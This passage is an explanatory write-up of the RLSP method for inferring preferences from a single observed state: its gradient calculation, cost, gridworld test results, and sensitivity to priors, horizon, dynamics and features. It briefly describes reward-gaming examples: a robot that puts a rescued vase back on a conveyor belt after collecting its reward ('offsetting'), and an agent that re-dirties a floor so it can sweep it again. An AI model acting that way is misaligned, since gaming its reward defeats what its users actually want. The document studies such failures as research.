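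Shah and colleagues' formula also differs from the usual one in its choice of starting state, which matters even without chance. The usual formula averages the expected counts over all possible starting states, while theirs uses the state in which the particular past began. Suppose the robot thinks the vase was equally likely to be whole or broken when Alice started, three steps ago. If it is whole now, it must have been whole then, so the expected number of states with a broken vase is 2.125. Averaging over both starts would give 3.06, because a vase that starts broken stays broken in all four states. The robot would then give Alice some credit for the vase having started whole, which was not her doing.

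### The calculation in steps

The gradient is now an average of sums, but the average still runs over every past. Like the likelihood calculation, Shah and colleagues' method avoids listing the pasts by keeping a running total for each state. They define $G_t(s)$ as the sum, over all pasts that reach state $s$ at time $t$, of each past's probability times the total of its $g$ values so far. Because $g$ is the slope of the log-probability of a choice, $G_t(s)$ is the slope of $p_t(s)$. Differentiating the recursion for $p_t$ therefore gives the recursion for $G_t$.

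For a given $\theta$, the robot does the following:

1. Work backwards from $t = 0$ with soft value iteration to get Alice's policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ at every time.

2. Work backwards again, from $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = f(s)$, to get the expected feature counts $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$.

3. For every state, action and time before 0, compute $g_t(s,a)$ from the feature counts.

4. Work forwards from the probabilities of the starting states, $p_{-T}(s)$, with the same recursion as for the likelihood, to get the probability $p_t(s)$ of being in each state at each time.

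5. Work forwards from $G_{-T}(s) = 0$ to get the slopes of those probabilities:

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,\big(p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\big)$$

6. Look up the observed state and divide:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{G_0(s_0)}{p_0(s_0)}$$

Inside the brackets in step 5, $G_t(s)$ carries forward the contribution of earlier choices, and $p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)$ adds the contribution of the latest one. If the robot has a prior over the weights, it adds the slope of the log-prior to the result.

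The calculation for the vase over three steps is small enough to follow by hand at $\theta = 0$, where Alice picks each action half the time. The table leaves out careless choices because only careful ones leave the vase whole.

| Time | Expected broken states from a whole vase, $\mathcal{F}_t$ | Expected broken states from a broken vase, $\mathcal{F}_t$ | $g_t$ for being careful | Probability that the vase is whole, $p_t$ | Slope of that probability, $G_t$ |
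|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.125 | 4 | −0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.25 | 3 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.4375 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.40625 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 0.125 | −0.265625 |

For example, the second row of the last column is half of $(1 \times (-0.875) + 0)$, and the third is half of $(0.5 \times (-0.75) - 0.4375)$. The answer is $-0.265625 / 0.125 = -2.125$.

Since the dynamics are deterministic, feature counts alone give the same answer. The vase was never broken in the only possible past, so the observed count is 0. If Alice started again with a whole vase and a weight of 0, the vase would be broken with probability 1/2 after one step, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three. The expected count is $1/2 + 3/4 + 7/8 = 2.125$, so the gradient is $0 - 2.125 = -2.125$.

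Her first careful choice contributes the most, $-0.875$, because carelessness at that point would have left the vase broken in three states. The last choice contributes $-0.5$ because it affects only one state.

If the robot finds the vase broken, the seven possible pasts give different gradients. The past in which Alice breaks it at the last step gives $1 - 2.125 = -1.125$, the two in which she breaks it at the second step each give $-0.125$, and the four in which she breaks it at the first step each give $+0.875$. The average of all seven is about $+0.30$. The steps above give the same figure without listing the pasts, by dividing $G_0$ for a broken vase, $+0.265625$, by the probability of that state, 0.875. The values of $G_0$ for the broken and intact vase sum to zero because any probability that one final state gains has to come from the other.

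### From slope to estimate

The robot raises the weight on broken vases when the gradient is positive and lowers it when the gradient is negative, because this makes the observed room more probable. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that currently hypothesizes that the user wants to break the vase. In the pasts that the robot imagines by working back from the room it sees, the vase is whole. When it simulates the user forwards from the start of those pasts, she breaks the vase. The robot therefore lowers the reward for a broken vase.

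Gleave and Toyer explain that comparing feature counts makes sense because, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average counts earn the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Someone fitting Alice's noisy policy to recordings can therefore attach a penalty to each feature whose counts don't match, and those penalties are the reward weights.

The robot's designer chooses a step size, which affects how far the robot moves the weight at each step. With a step size of 0.25 and a unit-variance prior, the weight on broken vases goes from 0 to −0.53, −0.75, −0.85 and −0.88, and settles at about −0.92, the estimate already found from the formula. At that weight, the simulated Alice still leaves the vase broken in 0.92 of her states on average, although it was never broken in the real past. The slope of the log-prior is +0.92, which cancels this gap, so the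 robot stops updating the weight.

With recordings, Ziebart and colleagues note that the problem is convex, so standard gradient methods converge to the maximum-likelihood weights. This guarantee does not hold for a single state, because two quite different pasts can explain it. Suppose Alice chooses once between crossing a hall on the carpet, crossing it on the tiles and staying where she is. The robot finds her on the far side, and it has one weight for carpet and one for tiles. Liking either surface would explain why she crossed.

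With a prior variance of 100, two estimates are equally good. One gives carpet a weight of 3.29 and tiles 0.14, and the other swaps these weights. A robot that starts with a slightly higher weight for carpet will end at the first, with no sign that the second exists. With a prior variance of 1, there is a single best estimate, 0.15 for each. A tight prior therefore limits the size of the weights and can also stop the robot from committing to one of several explanations that fit equally well.

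### What the calculation costs

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the number of features. In steps 2, 3 and 5, the robot goes through every time step, state, action and possible next state, and handles $d$ numbers for each combination. The cost of one gradient therefore grows as

$$T \cdot S^2 \cdot A \cdot d$$

Computing the policy and the state probabilities takes fewer operations because neither computation has a factor of $d$. If every action has only one possible result, the robot considers only one next state each time, so the factor of $S^2$ becomes $S$.

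For a room with 100 states, five actions, five features and 20 steps, each recursion over features takes about 5 million operations, or about 50,000 if the dynamics are deterministic. An ordinary computer does either almost at once. Going from 20 steps to 21 adds a twentieth to the number of operations, whereas a method that listed every action sequence would have five times as many to list.

The robot has to repeat this computation many times, because every change in the weights changes Alice's policy and therefore all the tables. Gleave and Toyer describe the same loop in ordinary IRL, where the program solves exactly for the policy under the current weights, updates the weights by one step and then solves again.

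The amount of computation grows linearly with each of the numbers of actions, features and time steps. The number of states is the main limit, because it multiplies with every object that can change. A room of 25 squares with one vase has 50 states, since Alice can be on any square and the vase can be whole or broken. With ten vases it has 25,600 states, and about 655 million pairs of a state and a possible next state. Twenty vases would give more than 26 million states, so even the deterministic version would need a table with 26 million rows for every time step. Shah and colleagues say the main direction for further work is realistic environments, where nobody can list the states.

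## What did the gridworld tests show?

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds. The simplest test would be to let the robot act on the inferred reward alone, but this would show little. The inferred reward usually ranks the observed state highest, because Alice ended up there. The robot starts in that state, so if it can do nothing, it probably will. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The robot would then avoid breaking vases, but only because it never moved.

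The 2019 tests measured whether RLSP could repair faulty instructions. The instructions for the robot's job left out something important, and the inferred reward had to supply it.

### How the tests worked

Each world has a *true reward*, which covers everything Alice cares about, and a *specified reward*, which the designer wrote down for the robot's task. In the room with the vase, the specified reward gives credit only for being at the purple door, and the true reward adds a weight of −1 on broken vases. Lindner and colleagues, who later reused the worlds and list these weights, say the specified reward was chosen to encourage bad behaviour.

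The robot knows the dynamics, the features, the state in which Alice started and the state in which she left the world. It doesn't know the true reward. RLSP produces a set of weights $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$, using a Gaussian prior, and the robot then plans with

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that sets how much the instructions count against the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues scored the robot by the true reward it collected, as a fraction of what the best possible policy would collect. They also looked at the inferred weights to see whether they made sense.

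The choice of $\lambda$ can change what the robot does. In the ten-step room from earlier, the direct path earns 6 points but leaves the vase broken for eight steps, while the detour earns 4. Suppose the robot has inferred a weight of −0.92 on broken vases and nothing else. The direct path is then worth $6\lambda - 7.36$ and the detour $4\lambda$, so the robot takes the detour if $\lambda$ is below 3.68 and breaks the vase if it is above. The inferred reward also covers whatever Alice was doing, such as walking to another door, so if $\lambda$ is very small the robot may do that instead of its own job.

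The authors tuned $\lambda$ for every method, including the ones they compared with RLSP. This makes the comparison fairer, but tuning requires a way to tell good behaviour from bad. In a gridworld, behaviour can be checked against the true reward, whereas the designer of a household robot has no such check. The results therefore show how each method does with a well-chosen $\lambda$, but not how to choose $\lambda$ without knowing the true reward.

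### The methods RLSP competed with

One comparison robot simply follows the specified reward. Another adds a penalty for any deviation from the observed state, measured in features:

$$R(s) = \theta_{\text{spec}}^{\top} f(s) - \lambda\, \lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$$

(The paper prints a plus sign, which gives a penalty only if $\lambda$ is negative.) This robot needs the features but not a model of how Alice behaves.

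The third comparison method is relative reachability. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising a robot for cutting off states that it could otherwise still have reached. The penalty at time $t$ is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. In the version Shah and colleagues used, $R(x; y)$ is the probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$ under the best policy for getting there.

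In a room with one vase, a robot that walks from one square to another gets no penalty, because it can walk back. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach the half of all states in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is 1/2. With two vases, breaking one gives a penalty of 1/2 and breaking both gives 3/4. Krakovna and colleagues designed the penalty to grow with each broken vase, because a simpler rule based only on whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

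A later revision of the same paper describes a problem with comparing the world to what would have happened if the robot had never acted. For example, a robot might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The revision calls this *offsetting* and avoids it by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step only. The gridworld tests used the earlier version, so they don't compare RLSP with the best version of the competing method.

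### The room with the vase

In the first world, Alice has crossed the room to a door and the vase is intact. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot took a detour to the purple door. A robot given only the specified reward walked through the vase.

The agent also avoided breaking the vase with either penalty. The deviation penalty discourages breaking it because that changes the broken-vase feature, and relative reachability discourages it because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. This test shows that RLSP can supply a missing preference, but it gives no reason to choose RLSP over either penalty.

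RLSP also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, although the observed state should reveal very little about whether Alice likes them. The routes to the door Alice used mostly cross carpet, so she is slightly more likely to end up at that door if she likes carpet. A robot that knows exactly where she started has only a few plausible routes to consider, and it mistakes a feature they happen to share for a preference. The weight fell to nearly zero when the robot did not know where she started.

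The mistake was harmless here because the true reward doesn't depend on carpets. It would matter in a house where Alice wanted a robot with dirty wheels to stay off the carpets.

### The toy train

The second world adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. There is a new feature for whether the train is broken, and one for each place the train can be. The specified reward is still only the purple door, and the true reward also penalises broken vases and trains. Shah and colleagues built this world to test whether a method can distinguish the robot's effects from changes that happen on their own.

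The deviation penalty failed because it led the robot to break the train immediately, to keep it where it was. Breaking the train lowers the penalty because of how the features record the train's position. Suppose the penalty uses straight-line distance. A train that has moved one square differs from the observed state in two features, because its old place has gone from 1 to 0 and its new place from 0 to 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A broken train on its original square differs in one feature, so the distance is 1. The robot would therefore get a larger penalty for an intact train than for a broken one at every step except when the intact train passed its original square.

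Krakovna and colleagues found the same kind of interference with penalties that use the starting state as the baseline. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the robot takes the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would be irreversible. Relative reachability with a do-nothing baseline doesn't have this problem. In the toy train world, the train would also have moved if the robot had stayed still, so the robot had no reason to stop it, and it left both the train and the vase intact.

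RLSP did the same, but by inferring negative weights on broken vases and broken trains, for the reason already given for the vase. It put no weight on any position of the train, even though the position changes all the time, because no such weight makes the observed state easier to explain. The train moves whatever Alice does, just as the dust settles. The robot crossed a carpet to reach the door, avoiding the vase and the train.

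### Apples

In the apple world, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no instructions and has to work out its task. The world has three apple trees and a basket for the apples. The features are the number of apples in baskets, the number on trees, whether the robot is carrying an apple, and each place the robot can stand. Alice started with an empty basket and left two apples in it. The true reward gives a weight of 1 to each apple in the basket.

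The specified reward is zero, so every action is equally good and the robot that follows it acts arbitrarily. The deviation penalty can never add to the reward, so the robot with that penalty does best by standing still and scoring zero. The robot with relative reachability didn't harvest apples either. Neither result is surprising, since a penalty can only discourage changes and harvesting apples is a change. The test shows that inferring preferences can do something penalties cannot, but it isn't an even comparison.

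RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in baskets, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The robot harvested apples as intended, though only the basket weight matches the true reward. The other two probably arise because harvesting always involves taking an apple off a tree and carrying it, so one observed state isn't enough to distinguish the goal from the steps needed to reach it. In this world the extra weights also favor harvesting. If the robot could drop apples on the ground, the negative weight on apples on trees would give it some reward for stripping the trees even if no apple reached the basket.

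This robot did not stay in the observed state, although its reward came entirely from that state. The basket feature counts apples and the reward is a weighted sum of features, so if two apples are better than none, three are better than two, and the robot carries on where Alice stopped. If the designers had instead supplied a separate feature for each possible number of apples, RLSP might have given its highest weight to "exactly two apples", and the robot would have had little reason to pick a third. The choice of features can therefore affect whether the robot continues Alice's work or preserves the result.

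### Batteries

The fourth world tests whether a method can recognise a side effect that Alice wants. It is the train world without the vases and carpets, and the train can't break. The train now runs on batteries and stops if it goes ten steps without a new one. The robot can pick up a battery and put it in the train, but the supply is never replenished. The features are the number of batteries, whether the train is running, each position of the train and each door. Alice started with two batteries and left one, with the train still running.

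The true reward is for the train running and the robot being at the purple door. In the easy version of the instructions, the specified reward matches the true reward, so the robot only has to follow it. In the hard version, the specified reward is only for being at the door, so a robot that follows it lets the train stop.

Both penalties treat the used battery as damage. They failed the hard version and passed the easy one only when the penalty's weight was small, so too large a weight could make the robot fail even when its instructions were correct. The stepwise baseline in the later revision of relative reachability would not obviously help, because once the battery is in the train, the robot can never return to a state where the battery is unused, whichever moment the comparison starts from.

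RLSP passed both versions. The robot picked up the battery, went to the purple door and left the door only to deliver the battery to the train. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries. The second conclusion is wrong, but RLSP can hardly distinguish it from the first using the observed state, since using up a battery is the only way to keep the train running.

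The error did no damage because the robot could do nothing with a battery except put it in the train. In a real house, a robot that thought Alice disliked batteries could throw them away. The robot acted correctly in the test, but checking whether its reward was also correct would require a world where it could throw batteries away.

### The vase that Alice never passed

In the last world, the vase is far from the shortest path between Alice's start in the bottom left corner and her goal, the black door, but it is on the robot's path to the purple door. RLSP inferred a weight close to zero on broken vases, and the robot broke the vase. With either penalty, the robot avoided the vase, because neither penalty depends on where Alice walked.

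Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken this vase only by taking a long detour. The model gives such paths very little probability, so her not taking one is hardly evidence that she cares about the vase. As an invented example, suppose a simulated Alice who doesn't care about vases leaves the vase broken in 0.01 of her states on average. The slope of the log-likelihood at a weight of zero is then −0.01, and with a unit-variance prior the estimated weight is about −0.01.

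In the ten-step room, that weight would lower the direct path's score by only 0.08 points. The robot would go around the vase only if $\lambda$ were below 0.04, and at that setting it would barely take its instructions into account. Tuning $\lambda$ therefore helps little when there is so little evidence.

Shah and colleagues count this world as a failure and a limitation of the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues say it shows what cannot be learned, and that a good algorithm should conclude little about vases there. Both descriptions are fair. The inference is correct, because an intact vase in a place Alice never visits is almost no evidence about her preferences. The robot's behaviour is still wrong, because it treats a lack of evidence that she minds broken vases as evidence that she doesn't.

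People might well keep a valuable vase in a corner they don't visit, so this result matters beyond one gridworld. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it did avoid the vase, because the vase might have been in her way from where she started.

### Reading the results together

The authors summarise the results with ticks and crosses, which amount to the following:

| Method | Room with vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
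|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward alone | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Deviation penalty | Pass | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Partial | Fail | Pass |
| RLSP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

"Partial" means that the robot passes only if the penalty has a small weight.

RLSP passes five of the six tests and relative reachability passes three, but this difference depends on which tests were included. In three of them (the room, the train and the far-away vase), the robot only has to avoid breaking something. Relative reachability passes all three and RLSP passes two. RLSP's lead comes entirely from the apple and battery tests, where Alice wants the robot to change something. On this evidence, a designer concerned only with breakage would have some reason to prefer relative reachability.

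The apples and the hard battery test support the argument for inferring preferences. A penalty on impact can't distinguish a used battery that keeps a train running from a broken vase, because both are irreversible. The difference is that Alice wants the train running and doesn't want the vase broken. RLSP made that distinction from a single state, without anyone telling it that the train mattered, though the result comes from one small world.

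### What the worlds took for granted

Shah and Krasheninnikov say they designed the gridworlds to showcase the properties of RLSP. That is a reasonable way to test a new idea, and they included a world where it fails. But the gridworlds are not a sample of the problems a robot would meet, so we can't use the number of passes to estimate how often RLSP would work elsewhere. They also chose Alice's starting state and the single observed state in each world. No real person acted in these worlds, so the tests can't show whether real people leave traces that fit the Boltzmann-rational model.

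The results depended heavily on the features the robot was given. Anyone who lists the number of broken vases as a feature has already decided that broken vases might matter, and the robot only has to infer the sign and size of the weight. A designer who forgot vases when writing the specified reward might also forget them when listing the features. If so, RLSP would have no weight to adjust and would break the vase. The method helps only when a designer can list what might matter without knowing whether Alice likes or dislikes it. Listing features is easier than writing a full reward, since nobody has to decide how bad a broken vase is compared with a long walk, but the tests still relied on someone doing it in advance.

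RLSP put unwanted weights on carpets, carried apples and batteries, yet the robot behaved well in each case. A pass therefore shows only that the inferred reward was good enough for that world. Shah and colleagues report the unwanted weights, but they didn't test whether an inferred reward still produced good behaviour in a different room. Anyone using RLSP to learn what Alice is like, and not just how to act in the room she has left, would need that test.

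### Tidying a room

Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 paper tested a household robot that looks at a room and works out how its owner likes things arranged, though that would be an obvious use for this idea. Both groups use a messy room to show what the method can't learn. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not encourage cleanliness, even though her instructions might. The example of Bob, who was too busy to clean, shows the same limit.

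Besides failing to encourage cleaning, the likelihood model would treat a mess that Alice could have cleared up as evidence that she didn't mind it, as it would with dust she could have wiped away. The more time she had, the stronger the evidence would be. If Bob's work were among the features, the robot could explain his mess by a high weight on work and leave open how much he likes a tidy room. Without that feature, it would conclude that he doesn't care about tidiness.

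In a 2021 blog post, Lindner and colleagues use cleaning as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. A robot has to decide whether a business card with chewing gum stuck to it is rubbish or a keepsake, and whether clothes on the floor should go in the wash or back in the closet. If it earns a reward each time it sweeps up rubbish, it may tip the rubbish out and sweep it up again. In a footnote, they describe a small girl who did this after her father praised her sweeping. These problems are good reasons to want a method that infers preferences from the state of a room, but the post doesn't report testing one on them.

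Of the tests in the two papers, the apple world comes closest to testing tidying. Alice moved objects to where she wanted them, and the robot saw the result and continued her work. Tidying is harder in at least one respect, because books, shoes and notebooks each have their own place and somebody would have to supply a feature for each, whereas all the apples go in the same basket and a single feature counts them.

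The apple world also involves a job that Alice had already begun, and the robot continued it by picking apples. Similarly, if she had put five books on a shelf and left three on the floor, a robot with a feature for shelved books would probably shelve the other three. If all eight were on the floor, none of the job would be done, and the robot would have no reason to think she wanted them shelved.

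## What must the robot know in advance, and what happens when it is wrong?

In the main gridworld tests, the robot had correct information about everything except what Alice wanted. A household robot would have to guess where she started, how long she was there, what each action does and which features might matter. Some wrong guesses only weaken the inference, but others lead the robot to conclude the opposite of the truth.

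### Where Alice started

Shah and colleagues ran each gridworld a second time with a robot that didn't know Alice's starting state and treated every state as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). The inferred rewards changed in these ways:

| World | Inferred reward when the start was unknown |
|---|---|
| Room with vase | Weaker dislike of broken vases, and almost no weight on carpets |
| Toy train | Weaker dislike of broken vases, slightly stronger dislike of broken trains |
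| Apples | Weaker liking for apples in baskets |
| Batteries | Slightly weaker dislike of batteries, and a tiny liking for a train that runs down |
| Far-away vase | Enough dislike of broken vases for the robot to walk round the vase |

The far-away vase is the surprising row, since the robot did better with less information. A small example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the vase is in Alice's way only if she started on the left side of the room, and that she then chooses once between acting carefully and carelessly. With a unit-variance prior on the weight, an intact vase gives an estimate of −0.40 if the robot knows she started on the left and 0 if it knows she started on the right. If either side is equally likely, the likelihood of a whole vase is

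$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

and the estimate is −0.16. The same uncertainty that weakens the evidence in one case creates some in the other. In the gridworld, the shortest way from the purple door to the black door goes through the vase, so an Alice who started at the purple door would have had to avoid it.

Shah and colleagues say that a robot that knows the starting state "overfits" to the few pasts that fit it, and that uncertainty about the start prevents this by adding more varied pasts. This explains the carpets well but is less convincing for the vase, because Alice did start in the corner and did not have to take care around the vase. The robot spares the vase because it considers pasts that never happened, and this works only because Alice does mind broken vases. If the object had been a cobweb that she would have swept away had she passed it, the same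 reasoning would have led the robot to protect it.

In the battery world, the observed state implies that the battery went into the train two steps before the robot arrived. If the train had started nearly flat, Alice must have let it stop when she could have prevented it, so the robot gives a slight positive weight to the train running down. The robot still delivered the battery in both versions of the test. It no longer had much reason to want the train running, so it probably delivered the battery because it still thought Alice disliked batteries, and putting one in the train was the only way to get rid of it.

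The prior over starting states can matter a great deal, although Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP is quite robust to a uniform prior and that designers need not be particularly careful about the choice. Their evidence is one alternative prior in five small worlds. Suppose Alice can add one apple to a basket at each of two steps, and the robot finds two apples. If the robot knows that the basket started empty, it estimates a weight of +0.71 on apples. If the basket was equally likely to have started with none, one or two, then Alice added two, one or none. The probabilities of those three add up to one whatever she wants, so the likelihood is flat and the estimate is 0. In the paper's apple world, the uniform prior reduced the weight, but not to 0, and the robot still harvested apples.

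### How long Alice was there

The robot also needs the past horizon $T$. Shah and colleagues varied the value the robot assumed, kept the robot's own time to act fixed, and measured the true reward it collected. They used the uniform prior because, with a known starting state, Alice often could not have reached the observed state in the assumed number of steps.

The robot generally did worse when it assumed too short a past, because one or two actions could serve many different goals and so leave it unsure about Alice's reward. In the vase example, the estimate is −0.92 with three steps, but it would be −0.40 if the robot thought she had taken only one.

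Assuming too long a past affected prohibitions and tasks differently. A robot that assumes ten steps instead of three estimates −1.16 for the vase, which makes it overly cautious. The error is worse for apples. Suppose Alice had only two steps and added an apple at each, so the correct estimate is +0.71. A robot that assumes ten steps, with a chance to add an apple at each, infers that she passed up eight apples and estimates −0.29. It would then leave the trees alone, or even take apples out of the basket if it could. Shah and colleagues give the same explanation for the falling score in the apple world: someone who has collected two apples in 100 steps can't have cared about them much.

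The robot's performance also fell in the battery world. One battery keeps the train running for ten steps, so if Alice has been there for 100 steps and the train is still running, she must have waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which no reward makes sensible.

Shah and colleagues report that even with a wrong $T$, performance fell only to about what the specified reward achieves by itself, so RLSP "does not hurt". But they chose most of the specified rewards to produce bad behaviour, so doing no worse than them is weak evidence that RLSP is harmless. In the apple world, the specified reward was zero, so there were no useful instructions for a wrong inference to interfere with. A robot that is told to pick apples but wrongly infers that Alice dislikes them could well do worse than one that simply followed its instructions, and the experiment did not include such a case.

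Shah and colleagues are more cautious about real homes. People make long plans that contain smaller plans, and a robot that assumes too short a horizon accounts for only part of a plan. They think this could lead the robot to infer bad rewards, especially if it has little idea where Alice started, but they don't know how serious the problem would be.

### Treating the robot's arrival as the end

Even with the right $T$, the simulated Alice behaves as though nothing will matter to her once the robot arrives. Shah has called this a bad model, since she will go on living there. He gives the example of a robot switched on the day before Alice moves house. The living room is full of boxes, and the robot may infer that she wants them there. A person would see that the boxes are a step in a longer plan.

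The assumption came from maximum causal entropy IRL, in which a recorded demonstration has a real ending. Shah says there was no good reason to apply it to a single state, and that he and his co-authors noticed the mistake only when they were nearly done. The results were good enough that they did not redo the work with an Alice who expects to keep acting indefinitely.

For things that last, such as vases, the error is modest. If Alice gives broken vases a weight of −1, the vase is still whole after three steps with probability 0.54, partly because she takes less care near the end. If she expects to live with the vase for ten more steps, the probability is 0.98. A milder dislike is then enough to explain an intact vase, and the estimated weight moves from −0.92 to about −0.80. Unfinished work is a harder case because flour and eggs on the counter are worth nothing to an Alice whose world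 ends before the cake is baked. The only explanation the model allows is that she likes having them there.

### How the world works

A robot that is wrong about the dynamics can draw a confident conclusion from no evidence. In Shah's example, a robot can distinguish a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, so it concludes that Alice wants her vase dusty.

Suppose the robot believes that a unit of dust appears only when Alice chooses to put one there, and that she has that choice at each step. If it sees one unit after one step, it estimates her weight on dust as +0.40, and if it sees three units after three steps, it estimates +0.84. The correct weight is 0 in both cases. The error grows with the number of steps because the robot treats each new unit of settled dust as another one Alice chose to add.

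A robot can also miss evidence because it lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have kept off it, and the robot should too. The robot can infer this only if it knows that feet leave marks on this carpet.

Shah and colleagues note that nobody can learn dynamics from one observation, and suggest that the robot build a model while it acts and revise its view of Alice's preferences as the model improves. Without a model of the dynamics, the robot could still look for patterns in the state, such as many intact vases and no broken ones. Shah points out that such patterns can mislead it. Most cliffs have no warning signs, so the robot might stop people from putting them up.

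Shah is not too worried about this requirement in the long run, because how dust behaves is a fact about the world, not about anyone's values, and he expects powerful AI systems to know such facts. General knowledge may not be enough, however, since the robot has never seen how often careless people knock over this particular vase. Shah guessed that slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of available actions would lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that ordinary IRL from long recordings would be less affected.

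### Which features to count

If the designers supply no features and let the reward be any function of the state, the robot can always explain what it sees with a reward of 1 for that exact state and 0 for every other. As the robot scales this reward up, the simulated Alice heads for the observed state by any available route. If she can reach it in time and stay there, the probability of observing that state approaches one. This explanation works equally well whether the vase is broken or whole, and under it the angle of a chair matters as much as the vase. A robot that acted on it would try to keep everything exactly where it was.

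A short list of features rules out such rewards. With a single weight for the number of broken vases, the robot can't represent that Alice wants one particular vase whole and another broken. Shah is unsure whether a good list is more like a fact about the world or a value judgement. Some ways of dividing up a room seem natural, but perhaps only because people already use them. Lindner and colleagues later replaced the handwritten list with learned features.

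Even a sensible list can contain features that always change together, as the used battery and the running train did. The simplest version has one step, in which Alice either keeps her battery or puts it in the train. The probability that she uses it is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_{\text{train}}}}{e^{\theta_{\text{train}}}+e^{\theta_{\text{battery}}}}$$

which depends only on the difference between the two weights. She may love the train and not care about batteries, or hate batteries and not care about the train, and the observed state is equally probable. The Gaussian prior decides between them by preferring small weights, and the cheapest way to get a given difference is to share it equally. The estimates are +0.34 for the train and −0.34 for the battery. The robot's dislike of batteries therefore comes from the prior, and no amount of care in the calculation would remove it.

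The robot could separate Alice's desire to run the train from a desire to get rid of the battery if she had had another option, such as throwing the battery away. If she used it in the train instead, she passed up an easier way to get rid of it, and the estimates become +0.52 for the train and −0.23 for the battery.

A feature missing from the list causes a related problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of whatever the state leaves out, such as people's beliefs and the constraints on them. If Alice can't reach the top shelf and the model doesn't include her height, every plate on a low shelf counts as evidence that she likes plates to be there.

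### Rewards that no behaviour can distinguish

The batteries are a small case of a general problem. Economists and computer scientists have studied which rewards an observer could identify from unlimited recordings of a person's behaviour. Their answer also limits what a single state can show, because Alice's reward affects the observed state only through her policy. If two rewards lead to the same policy, the observed state is equally probable under both, so it can't help the robot tell them apart.

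Take a reward $r(s,a)$ and any function $h$ that gives each state a number. Then build a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $\beta$ is a discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Under this change, Alice gains $h(s')$ when she arrives in a state and loses it when she leaves, so over a long stretch the gains and losses cancel and she has no reason to act differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that rewards on states and actions can be identified only up to changes of this kind, however rich the data.

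*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that one reward in this family is the logarithm of Alice's own action probabilities. This reward explains her behaviour perfectly, but an observer who uses it learns only that she prefers the actions she tends to take. A reward for being in exactly the state the robot sees has the same problem when the robot has a single state instead of a recording.

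RLSP is better placed than these results suggest in one respect, because its rewards depend on the state alone and have only a few weights. The lecture note gives the exact condition under which recordings identify a reward on states, apart from an added constant. There must be no function $\Phi$, except a constant one, for which

$$\Phi(s) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

comes out the same for every action $a$ in a state. The vase meets the condition, since carelessness leads to a broken vase and care to a whole one, so any $\Phi$ that tells them apart gives different results for the two actions. Dust fails it. If $\Phi$ is the amount of dust, the next amount is the same whatever Alice does. Nobody could learn how she feels about dust that she can't affect, even by filming her for years, which is why the state likelihood was flat in the weight on dust.

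In the vase example, someone with recordings of Alice making the one-step choice many times could see that she acts carefully in, say, 73% of cases, and infer a weight of −1. The robot sees only one outcome, in which she was careful, so the best-fitting weight goes to minus infinity unless a prior keeps it finite.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds another gap, because in its theorem rewards can also change freely wherever the person's behaviour has zero probability of going. A Boltzmann-rational Alice gives every available action some probability, so strictly this covers only what she could not have reached in the time she had. The far-away vase falls just outside the theorem because she had a tiny chance of reaching it.

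*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that two rewards related by $h$ predict the same behaviour as long as the dynamics stay the same, but can predict different behaviour when the dynamics change. The leftover ambiguity could therefore matter in a house with different dynamics, even though the wrong weights on batteries and carried apples were harmless in the gridworlds.

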